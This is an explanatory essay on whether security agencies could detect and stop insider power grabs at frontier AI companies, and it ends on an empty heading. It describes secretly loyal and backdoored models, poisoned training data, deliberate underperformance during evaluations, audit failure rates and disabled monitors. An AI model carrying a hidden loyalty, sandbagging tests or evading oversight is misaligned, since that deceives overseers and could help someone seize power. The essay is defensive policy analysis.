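# National security agencies as guardians against power grabs from inside AI companies

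## What an insider power grab is, and which agencies might guard against it

An insider power grab is an illegitimate seizure of political power by people who use their position inside an AI company or a government to control advanced AI. The companies at issue, known in the field as frontier AI companies or labs, are the few that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company insider is anyone whose job gives them access to those models or command over them, from an engineer to the chief executive. A state insider has the same access or command through a government post.

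One proposed safeguard against power grabs by company insiders is oversight by national security agencies, meaning intelligence, counterintelligence and defense bodies. Counterintelligence agencies detect and stop spying, sabotage and infiltration, traditionally by foreign powers. National security agencies might investigate a company's leaders before trusting them with secrets, station officials in its offices, or receive reports that are not made public. The debate mostly concerns American agencies because the leading companies and the newest rules are mostly American.

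### How AI could make a coup easier

The fullest account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The paper starts from how coups work without AI. In an interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson described two kinds. In a military coup, senior officers send troops to seize important buildings and announce that the old government has fallen. In an executive coup, a leader already in office fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody can refuse an order. Davidson's example is Venezuela.

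Following Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson treats a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and do not want to fire on one another. Plotters who hold the radio station and a few key buildings can therefore win with a small part of the army, as long as the rest believe the coup has already succeeded.

Both kinds of coup need many people. Soldiers have to obey, or at least stand aside, and civil servants and workers have to keep the country running afterwards. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies because soldiers there mostly stay loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to do the same. The head of a technology company starts with no soldiers. Forethought argues that AI could remove the need for human supporters once it surpasses top experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion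 and hacking. It estimates that a company could probably afford millions or billions of copies of such systems by 2030 if they ran as efficiently as the human brain. It identifies three ways these systems would make a coup easier.

An organization could come to run on an AI workforce that is loyal to one person. Human staff can object, stall or go to the press, but an AI system follows the priorities it was trained to have. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system will then carry out unethical orders as long as they are legal, including an order to tamper with the next model. Forethought applies the same reasoning to armies and civil services whose machines answer to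 a head of state.

AI systems could also have a secret loyalty, meaning they are built to serve one person or group while appearing to serve their stated purpose. An autonomous military robot might pass every security test and, once in service, join a coup when its secret controller orders it to. Davidson told Filan that having a tenth of the systems secretly loyal would be enough if the others defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models, which conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it, but Forethought regarded the AI deceptions of 2025 as basic and easy to discover.

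The last of the three is exclusive access, where only a few people can use a model's most dangerous capabilities. Forethought describes a company that automates its research, then the rest of its workforce, and acquires a vast number of factories and robots. When officials eventually try to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build tiny drones, which disable key military and civilian leaders and patrol the capital. The chief executive can do this without selling anything to an army, and the company has no employees left who could refuse to cooperate.

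Forethought stressed in April 2025 that all of this required AI far more capable than any that existed then. One part of it, exclusive access, has since occurred in a mild and temporary form. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because the model could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities, and for a time Anthropic alone decided who could use it. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had introduced a growing number of models with similar abilities, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Forethought's worst cases require one company to keep a long lead, but in this instance rivals caught up within months.

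### How a chief executive could pass on a secret loyalty

The three dangers reinforce one another. Forethought illustrates this with a scenario that starts in a chief executive's office and reaches the armed forces. The chief executive replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that openly obey its leadership, a step that looks like ordinary automation. The chief executive then orders those systems to build the next generation of models with a secret loyalty to the chief executive. Each generation designs its successor with the same loyalty, and no other human takes part.

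Eventually the military buys the company's models, or uses them to design drones and command software. Its testers examine what they receive, but someone inside the company instilled the loyalty several model generations earlier, and the models that carry it can try hard to pass the tests. Once the military is using these systems, the chief executive needs only to order them to seize power.

Forethought's first explanation for how an insider power grab could go unnoticed is the chief executive's authority. A chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use of the company's best model, on the grounds that monitoring slows work down or creates legal risk, and employees would find this hard to prevent even if they wanted to. Outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to the model's internals and training data. A secretly loyal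 model could also underperform on purpose during evaluations, so that outsiders underestimate the company's AI capabilities.

Any step in this scenario could fail. Forethought itself judged that planting a loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing would have been very difficult in 2025, because it took a large technical effort. It also allowed that detection methods may improve alongside concealment methods. The argument therefore depends on how many people a company will still need to build its next model and whether the testers' tools improve as fast as the company's own, both of which are hard to forecast.

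The answer also affects when oversight has to begin. If the loyalty enters early, even a careful check when the military buys the system comes too late, so someone has to watch the company before then. Forethought recommends that governments increase their oversight of frontier companies and build technical expertise in both the executive branch and the legislature. Giving security agencies a large part of that job is a more specific proposal, and its merits depend on what those agencies are.

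### The agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified and military networks. It belongs to the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The NSA has the largest formal role in judging AI models. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, the NSA's director decides which systems count as a "covered frontier model", based on a classified test of their hacking ability (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

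Within the NSA, the AI Security Center works with industry on protecting AI systems. Its page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, defines that task as keeping systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which is broad enough to cover a planted loyalty. But the threats the page describes are adversaries seeking a military and economic advantage over the United States. The center's first guidance, NSA (2024), is addressed to defense companies and owners of national security systems that run AI built by somebody else, so its audience doesn't include an AI developer's own leadership.

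The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates federal crimes and leads counterintelligence inside the United States. It is the only agency here whose officers can arrest a company executive as part of their ordinary work.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency does the background investigations for most federal security clearances, and it checks that private contractors protect the classified information they hold. It already works with thousands of companies, though most are defense contractors.

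The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the country's intelligence agencies and advises the president. In October 2026, Trump also named the current director, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force is to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure.

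The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals defend their networks. Under the June order, CISA's director advises the NSA's director on which models to designate. CISA has not always had the access it needs to form its own view of a model. In April 2026, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center could use Anthropic's Mythos but CISA could not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

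The Energy Department is on the list because its laboratories design nuclear weapons. Private contractors run most of those laboratories under the department's security rules, and the department issues its own clearances. It also runs the Genesis Mission, which funds the use of AI in science.

The Commerce Department's testing center is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It evaluates models under agreements with the companies. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reports that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed that month over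 who should evaluate models. The June order gave the NSA the final say.

CAISI, the obvious civilian alternative to the security agencies as overseer, has since become weak. A November 2026 Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. According to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026), its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

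Some of these names changed after Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", while keeping the existing legal definition (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The NSA's center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center, and CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the older names remain more familiar.

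Britain divides the work similarly. MI5 handles counterintelligence at home, GCHQ is the NSA's counterpart, and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre does much of what CISA does. United Kingdom Security Vetting investigates people for clearances. The AI Security Institute tests models, as CAISI does. It sits in a civilian ministry but appears to have close links to the intelligence services. The NSA's British counterparts have said they got access to Mythos through the institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

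### The three instruments

A security clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information. Officials first investigate the person, typically looking at finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and past conduct. A facility clearance is the same decision about a whole company. The company can get one only if its key managers either hold clearances themselves or accept formal exclusion from the classified work.

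An embedded official is a government employee whom an agency stations inside a company, with ongoing access to its people and systems. Because the official works in the building every day, they can notice what a company could hide from a visiting inspector, such as that a research team has disappeared or that a large share of the computers is running a project nobody will discuss.

In classified reporting, a company gives the government information under secrecy rules, so neither the public nor most of the legislature sees it. The company might report what its unreleased models can do, who may use them without restrictions, or how it trains them. Because commercial secrets and dangerous technical details stay protected, the company has one less reason to refuse.

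### The case for these agencies

The argument for involving the security agencies starts from the weakness of the other checks on a chief executive. Inside a company, the people who would have to check the chief executive mostly work for the chief executive. A head of security who refuses to switch off the monitoring of an executive's account can be fired the same day. The board can dismiss a chief executive, but it learns most of what it knows from management. Ordinary employees are a real check today because building a model takes many of them, but automation would erode that check. An overseer whom the company neither employs nor pays does not have these problems. Forethought makes the related point that government oversight is among the few safeguards that a leader bent on taking power cannot remove alone.

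Security agencies also have practical abilities that a new regulator would need years to build. They vet hundreds of thousands of people for positions of trust. They can receive a company's most sensitive technical details, including how to hack or copy its models, without making them public. The Energy Department has long experience with secure sites where private contractors do the work. Counterintelligence officers spend their careers looking for trusted people who secretly serve someone else, and Forethought compares a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy.

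Another advantage of national security agencies is access to rival models. Forethought fears that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, but an agency that buys from several developers could use one company's models to examine another's. A directive of June 2026 encourages the national security agencies to use a diverse group of suppliers. That August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", Defense One reported. An independent auditing firm would struggle to get as much access. Even so, rival models help little if one company pulls far ahead, the case that worries Forethought most.

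The state can also use force. If a chief executive began building drones in secret, an audit report would not stop the factory. Someone would have to enter the site, seize the computers and make arrests.

Involving the agencies could be worthwhile even if they could not stop a brilliant plotter. Forethought suspects that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Having a cleared official on site, or a duty to report unmonitored use of a model, could make the chance look much less easy. This is probably the most persuasive part of the case, since it requires only that the agencies raise the risk of exposure.

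That case describes what the agencies could do, but their current instructions on AI focus on other threats. Under the June directive, they are to guard frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The test for a covered frontier model measures hacking ability, which doesn't show whom the model serves. Executive Order 14409 mentions insider risk once, among the conditions for the government's own access to companies' models. It is also unclear whether clearances, embedded officials or classified reports would catch a company insider, especially one at the very top.

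Forethought also names heads of state and military officials, as well as the leaders of AI companies, as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. The NSA is already trying out Mythos to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, so one potential overseer is also using the capability. Anyone planning to bring such agencies further into the companies also has to ask whether doing so would put that capability into the hands of a state insider.

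## What an overseer would have to see

A clearance, an embedded official or a classified report can expose a plot only if it leaves evidence that someone outside the plot can reach. The example below uses an invented company and invented numbers to help work out what that evidence would be.

In a hypothetical case, an AI company has 5,000 employees. Sixty can change the training process, the long computation that turns data into a model. Twelve can use a version of the company's best model that has no safeguards and will carry out dangerous requests that the public version refuses. The chief executive, one of the twelve, wants the next model's secret loyalty. The chief executive takes 2 percent of the company's computing power for ten weeks, labels the work a confidential research project, and gives it to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents write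 tens of thousands of conversations in which an assistant quietly favors the chief executive, then mix them into the data for the last stage of training. The company tests the finished model, uses it internally for four months, and sells it to a defense agency.

### Permission

The plot first leaves a trace when someone gives the project computers and lets its agents alter training data. A careful company would record who asked, who agreed and why. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend requiring more than one person's approval to change a training set or deploy a new model. They also want logs of who approved each model, how the company tested it and how it is supposed to behave.

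In the example, the record could be accurate and still reveal nothing unusual, because chief executives ordinarily approve confidential projects. Like Forethought, Banerjee and Aarne expect senior leaders to be able to get around security controls, and they add that such leaders may influence internal reviews. The security team, which answers to the chief executive, keeps the record. An outsider would see it only if the company shared it voluntarily, the law forced the company to hand it over, or an employee leaked it.

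An overseer would also want to know who could overrule the chief executive, which may be a very small group. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas* (Fortune, 2026) describes one example, from the company's October 2026 filing to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, so public shareholders have almost no say. The co-founders' control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in that company for 90 days, so three people could in principle keep it.

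This is a stronger check than a company with one dominant founder would have, because seven people share the vote and the trust chooses most of the directors. It may also protect Anthropic from investors who would prefer fewer precautions. But the founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity and can do so without losing the vote, so an agency would learn little about who is in control from a list of shareholders. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. An overseer would have to know who the founders and trustees are and how the governance rules can be changed.

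### Computing power

The company's computing schedule lists the project name, number of chips and hours for every job. It would show the confidential project but not its purpose. Two percent is probably more than the chief executive needs, because changing a model's behavior in the last stage of training takes far less computing than training it from scratch. A smaller project would be hard to distinguish from the many experiments a large company runs.

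Computing power is unusual because someone outside the company may have records of its use. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider has billing and usage records. An overseer could use these to catch a false account of how much computing the company used, but they would rarely show what it was for. If the company owns its data centers, outsiders would have much less evidence, perhaps only electricity bills.

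Forethought recommends that companies share information about how they use their computing power. So far, outsiders have struggled to check this even with the company's cooperation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The plan included verifying how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but that part was dropped midway through the project, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research.

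### Data and code

The conversations that the agents wrote are the most direct evidence of the plot. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies record where each item of training data came from, which model generated it and who changed it afterwards, in storage that nobody can overwrite. They also suspect that companies underestimate the threat from insiders, and so check the data for the last stage of training less carefully than the text they collect from the internet. An outsider would need both the records and the data, which the company holds and regards as valuable secrets.

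Even with the training data, an overseer would find it difficult to identify the harmful part. Researchers at Anthropic showed that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a trigger, in models of up to 13 billion parameters (or weights, the numbers that training adjusts). Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much poisoned text an attacker would have to insert to plant a backdoor despite a filter. At about 1,150 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), 250 documents come to roughly 287,000 tokens. If the filter removes 99.9 percent of poisoned text, the attacker has to insert about 287 million tokens, which is 0.00029 percent of a training set of 100 trillion.

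The calculation covers crude triggers, and a loyalty that works in many situations probably needs more data. But a plotter inside the company can study the filters before writing the data. In tests of an attack called Phantom Transfer, a model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

The training code also has a history, which records the author and reviewer of every change. In the example the author is an AI agent, as it usually would be at a real company. Pistillo and colleagues report that, as of November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code the company merged. Claude also reviews proposed changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Those bugs were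 accidents that nobody had tried to hide.

A chief executive who uses agents in place of people has fewer employees who might object or talk. But the company can store every instruction an agent receives and every step it takes, and a conspiracy among people seldom leaves such a complete record.

Hardly anyone reads these transcripts. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 a week and people review about 50 of them, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate is at most one in a million of all transcripts. At OpenAI, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the coding agents' sessions went to human review. The monitors also look for agents that misbehave, whereas these agents would be doing what the chief executive told them to. And a chief executive might be able to switch the monitoring off. Anthropic acknowledges that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring".

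Another safeguard is a fingerprint, a short code computed from a model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. It would expose someone who replaced an approved model with a tampered one. It would not help if the approved model were itself secretly loyal to an insider, because the fingerprint would match. Fingerprints are harder to use during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Saving the full state of the training at every step would take enormous storage, and an auditor cannot check the result by repeating the training, because training runs don't repeat exactly.

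### Testing

After training, the remaining evidence is the model itself and the company's test results. The company holds both and decides how much access outside testers get. Several experiments suggest that this access largely determines what testers can find.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams, who did not know the objective, then tried to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer would, failed.

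The teams knew there was something to find, but a real inspector would not know that. Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran a similar game that year with models that underperformed on purpose, as Forethought fears a loyal model would during evaluations. Testers who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that were underperforming.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator to repeat the game thousands of times. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One of these was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator could chat with a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then had ten guesses at its hidden behavior. With chat alone, it found the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs, averaged over all 14 behaviors. The best tool, which used a second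 model to write many passages for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58 percent.

How the researchers trained the models mattered as much. Success averaged 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. The researchers had taught the hardest group its behavior through example conversations, the method in the invented case, and had then penalized those models in further training for admitting to that behavior.

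Tools that examine a model's internal workings did worse in these tests than the best questioning tools, which seems to conflict with the 2025 result. One possible explanation is that the team that failed in 2025 lacked both the weights and the training data, and lacking the data may have hurt it more. The AI investigator was also a fairly small model and often used its tools poorly.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the invented case. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to favor one politician. If a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of conversations designed to trigger it and in at most 1 percent of conversations about a different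 politician.

Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of questioning the models. None of them found anything when the auditor knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when the auditor also knew what triggered it. When the auditor knew which politician the loyalty served, the best method worked 17 percent of the time. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts, so a method that never worked in these tests could still have a true success rate of around one in ten.

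An overseer could work out whom a model is loyal to more easily in a company than in the experiment, because the twelve people with unguarded access would be the obvious suspects. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every suspect against every plausible trigger. With 12 suspects, 50 triggers and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 12,000 conversations, a manageable number. They warn that testing becomes impractical as the lists grow, and an auditor might never guess the right trigger. There would also be false alarms, because even auditors with full information about what to look for sometimes got loyal-looking answers from models that had no loyalty.

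Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate 100 random conversations from the training set for how concerning they were. When one in eight conversations was poisoned, seven got the highest rating, and five of those were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, three got the highest rating, and one of those was poisoned. The first sample would contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the highest rating caught fewer than half of them, but one is enough for an investigator to start asking questions. A more careful plotter could write data that looks harmless, as in Phantom Transfer.

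These were small or medium-sized models with fairly crude loyalties. Frontier models may well be harder to examine, because they increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers had trained to misbehave. An overseer who can only question the model will probably miss a well-hidden loyalty, but one who has the data, the code, the weights and a suspect would have a reasonable chance of finding it.

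### Internal use

For the next four months the loyal model works inside the company. It writes and reviews code and helps plan its successor, while the twelve use it without safeguards. The traces of this are in the company's usage logs and its list of people who have access without safeguards. A customer or a visiting tester would have no reason to see either record.

Apollo Research had warned about this period in April 2025, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. Stix and colleagues expected the most capable systems to be used first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that built them. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so automating their work is valuable, and a company that gets ahead this way may prefer to keep the system from its rivals.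 One of the two dangers the paper examines is that a company could accumulate power undetected until it disrupted democratic institutions.

The forecast's predictions about automation have largely come true. Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic was in the low single digits before February 2025, passed 80 percent by May 2026 and is now above 90 percent. More code does not always mean more progress, so a better measure may be the share of AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that it does most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. That share rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent between February and August 2026. In November, OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labor.

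People still set the overall direction and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. Anthropic reports that Claude does not run any measured part of the company's research entirely on its own. A chief executive therefore cannot yet do without staff, as one could in Forethought's full scenario, but could already give most of the work on a small project to agents.

Human approval may also be a weaker check than it appears. In a recent trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent was secretly promoting one option chose that option 86 percent of the time. In the invented company, managers might decide whether the loyal model's successor is safe based on a briefing that the loyal model wrote.

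A review before public release would miss most of this. The reviewers would examine the version with safeguards, while the twelve use the one without. By the time the review began, the loyal model would already have spent four months working on its successor. The reviewers would look at a finished product, but the better evidence is in a project that ended months earlier and in data they probably do not have. If the chief executive never released the company's strongest model, it would not be reviewed at all. The reports that companies publish on their models have a similar gap, because they cover individual models at release and include little about how the company uses AI to build the next one.

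### Sale to the government

Once the defense agency starts using the model, it can log every request and answer, so for the first time someone outside the company has their own records. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that agencies assume any model may be compromised, and so give it narrow tasks, isolate it from other systems and check its work continuously.

These precautions would limit the damage, but they might not reveal the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's models gave almost the same answers as the originals in ordinary conversations. The agency's logs could look normal for years if the model acted on its loyalty only in a constitutional crisis. The company would also still have its own copies, including the ones without safeguards.

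### Six tests for an overseer

Each stage of the case points to something an effective overseer would need. The six tests below apply to any agency and any instrument.

1. Does the overseer reach the top leaders? The chief executive approved the project and could overrule anyone who objected, so an overseer could check the other 4,999 employees perfectly and still miss the plot. The overseer needs to be able to ask what the chief executive's own account has done, and to report the answer to someone whom the chief executive cannot dismiss.

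2. Does the overseer have sources that the company does not control? In the example, the cloud provider's records of computing power are the best candidate. METR shows the limits of relying on the company. Anthropic gave it extensive access but then removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose that this had happened and share its main conclusions, but readers could not check them.

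3. Can the overseer detect a hidden loyalty? The experiments suggest that this takes the training data and a short list of suspects as well as the model. An overseer could also test the company's own defenses. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security does something similar when it projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

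4. Does the overseer see internal use? It would have to start when the company first uses a model, which could be months before a release. The overseer would need to know who can use the model without safeguards, whether anyone has switched off the monitoring, and how much of the work on the next model the current one is doing.

5. Can the overseer act in time? By the time of the sale, the loyalty may already have spread to the next model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerned the models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. It published that judgment on November 5, almost four months later. In the invented company, a verdict that took as long would arrive just as the defense agency received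 the model. An overseer also needs the power to stop a training run or a sale, since a warning alone leaves the decision with the chief executive.

6. Is the overseer unable to use the capability itself? A thorough search for a hidden loyalty may require the model's weights and a version without safeguards, which are what make the twelve dangerous. An agency that took a copy away would add its own staff to that group. Inspecting the model on the company's premises, on computers that neither side controls alone, would reduce this risk, though it would also make the inspection slower and easier for the company to obstruct.

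## What the law lets national security agencies investigate and stop

If the chief executive of the invented company is a US citizen and no foreign government is involved in the plot, American law gives most intelligence agencies almost no room to investigate the executive. The FBI has far more room, but its strongest methods depend on evidence of a crime, and the plot might not clearly be a crime until the company sells the model to the defense agency.

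### Who may investigate an American executive

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which gathers intelligence abroad, is the easiest to rule out. The National Security Act of 1947, which created the agency amid fears that it would become a secret police force, gives it no "police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". The CIA therefore cannot search the company's offices, investigate the loyalty of its staff or make it hand over records.

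Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, sets limits for the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. It defines counterintelligence as work against spying, sabotage, assassination and similar acts on behalf of foreign powers, organizations or people, or against international terrorism. It defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organizations and people, or about international terrorists. The order also protects "United States persons", such as an American chief executive or an American AI company. The term includes citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government controls the company.

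The agencies may collect information about US persons only for purposes that the order lists, under procedures that the attorney general approves. They may not collect foreign intelligence in order to learn about Americans' domestic activities. An American's plan to take over the US government without a foreign backer fits neither definition.

Consent is the main way around this. An agency may collect information that a US person agrees to provide, so a company can invite the NSA to test its models or an official to work in its offices. But a company consents through its leaders, so in the example the plotter would decide what the agency may see and could end the arrangement once it became inconvenient.

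The NSA could still help a criminal investigation. If its staff found signs of certain federal crimes while testing a model, they would have to report them to the attorney general. The order also lets the agency lend equipment and experts to the FBI. Few FBI agents would know how to search training data for a planted loyalty, so lending experts may be the most useful thing the NSA could do under present law. A president could widen the agency's role by amending the order without Congress, but could not change the 1947 Act or the Constitution alone.

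The attorney general's 2008 guidelines divide FBI inquiries into three levels. Agents need a legitimate purpose but no evidence of wrongdoing to open an assessment, in which they may read public records, interview people and recruit informants. A preliminary investigation requires some information or allegation pointing to a crime or a threat to national security, and it allows more intrusive methods, such as undercover operations. A full investigation requires specific facts that give reasonable grounds for suspicion, and agents may ask a judge for a search warrant or a wiretap only at this level. They may not open an inquiry at any level solely to monitor speech that the First Amendment protects.

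An employee's report that the chief executive had taken computers for a secret project would probably justify only an FBI assessment, since companies routinely run confidential projects. Agents would need to suspect a crime to go further.

The federal crimes closest to a coup are rebellion and seditious conspiracy. Anyone who incites, starts, assists or joins a rebellion against the authority of the United States faces up to 10 years in prison. Seditious conspiracy, which carries up to 20 years, is an agreement between two or more people to use force to overthrow the government, oppose its authority or obstruct its laws. Neither crime requires a foreign connection. In 2022 a jury convicted Stewart Rhodes, the founder of the Oath Keepers militia, of seditious conspiracy over the attack on the US Capitol. President Trump commuted his sentence in January 2025.

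AI makes these laws harder to apply. A conspiracy requires at least two people, but a chief executive who gives every step to AI agents may have no human partner. Prosecutors also usually rely on such partners as witnesses. The requirement of force is another obstacle, because a loyal model might shift power gradually and without violence, through the advice it gives and the code it writes. The law on rebellion can reach someone acting alone, but training a model months before anything happens is very different from starting a rebellion.

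No federal statute appears to forbid giving a model a hidden loyalty, but knowingly selling a disloyal model to the defense agency could be fraud. A sabotage law also forbids deliberately making defective defense material in order to obstruct the national defense, although a court would have to decide whether a language model counts as such material. The FBI would therefore have its best case only after the sale, when the model would already have spent four months helping to build its successor.

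The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency already inspects contractors. Its rules require each contractor to run a program against insider threats, and its inspectors may look at the people, rooms and networks that handle classified work. But they cannot inspect a commercial research project that uses no classified information, even if the same company does secret work on another floor. The agency's main sanction is to suspend or withdraw the company's permission to do classified work.

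### Why counterintelligence looks outward

These limits are largely a response to past abuses. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church found that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans because of their politics. The FBI had run a secret campaign, COINTELPRO, to disrupt civil-rights groups and other political movements. The CIA had kept files on domestic dissidents, and the NSA had collected Americans' telegrams.

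In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to wiretap people it regards as domestic threats. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created a secret court for spying cases. That court can approve surveillance of an American only on probable cause that the person is working for a foreign power, a term that includes international terrorist groups. It cannot approve surveillance of a purely domestic plotter, so the FBI would have to go to an ordinary judge with evidence of an ordinary crime. Loosening these rules to let security agencies watch chief executives more freely would also weaken protections for the government's critics and political opponents.

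Officials and their advisers also tend to see AI companies as victims. On July 21, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the country 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that several former officials asked for more protection of AI companies against foreign spies. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the response had "lagged way behind" because the fight against terrorism had drawn away resources. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected AI itself to help detect human spies.

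Cilluffo also said that counterintelligence needed rethinking, because the question was now "who holds the keys" and the answer was no longer the government alone. He meant that agencies should defend more places against foreign theft, and did not raise the question of what the people with the keys might do. Defense One notes that, apart from the June directive known as NSPM-11, the White House has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI, as it has for quantum technology.

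Proposals for much stricter security rest on the same assumption. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, compared AI companies to private nuclear facilities and called for government-audited data centers, federal vetting of staff and insider-threat programs. He had in mind insiders who might help China or Russia. He gave the FBI's Counterintelligence Division the job of stopping spies at companies on American soil, citing as an example of its work the indictment of a Chinese national for allegedly plotting to steal AI technology from Google.

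The law treats a spy of that kind as a thief because the spy takes secrets out of a company without permission, but a chief executive who runs the company's own model on its own computers has not taken anything. If a foreign state had recruited or paid the chief executive, the FBI could use its full counterintelligence powers, and the NSA could look for the chief executive's foreign contacts. Current mandates therefore cover an insider power grab quite well when a foreign state sponsors it, but an ambitious American chief executive would have little reason to seek a foreign sponsor.

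British law is broader. Under the Security Service Act 1989, MI5's job of protecting national security includes guarding against "actions intended to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy by political, industrial or violent means". This covers plots that involve no foreign backer or violence. MI5 could in principle investigate a British executive as soon as it had grounds to suspect such a plot, which matters because Google DeepMind is based in London.

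MI5 wound down its work on domestic subversion after the Cold War, when it judged the threat to be small. It has no power of arrest, so the police would have to act on what it found. It needs a warrant approved by both a minister and a judge to intercept communications, and the 1989 Act forbids it to further the interests of any political party. The AI Security Institute, which has the technical staff, tests models by agreement with the companies. MI5 therefore has the right mandate, but the technical expertise is at the Institute and most of the leading companies are in another country.

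### Contracts and emergency powers

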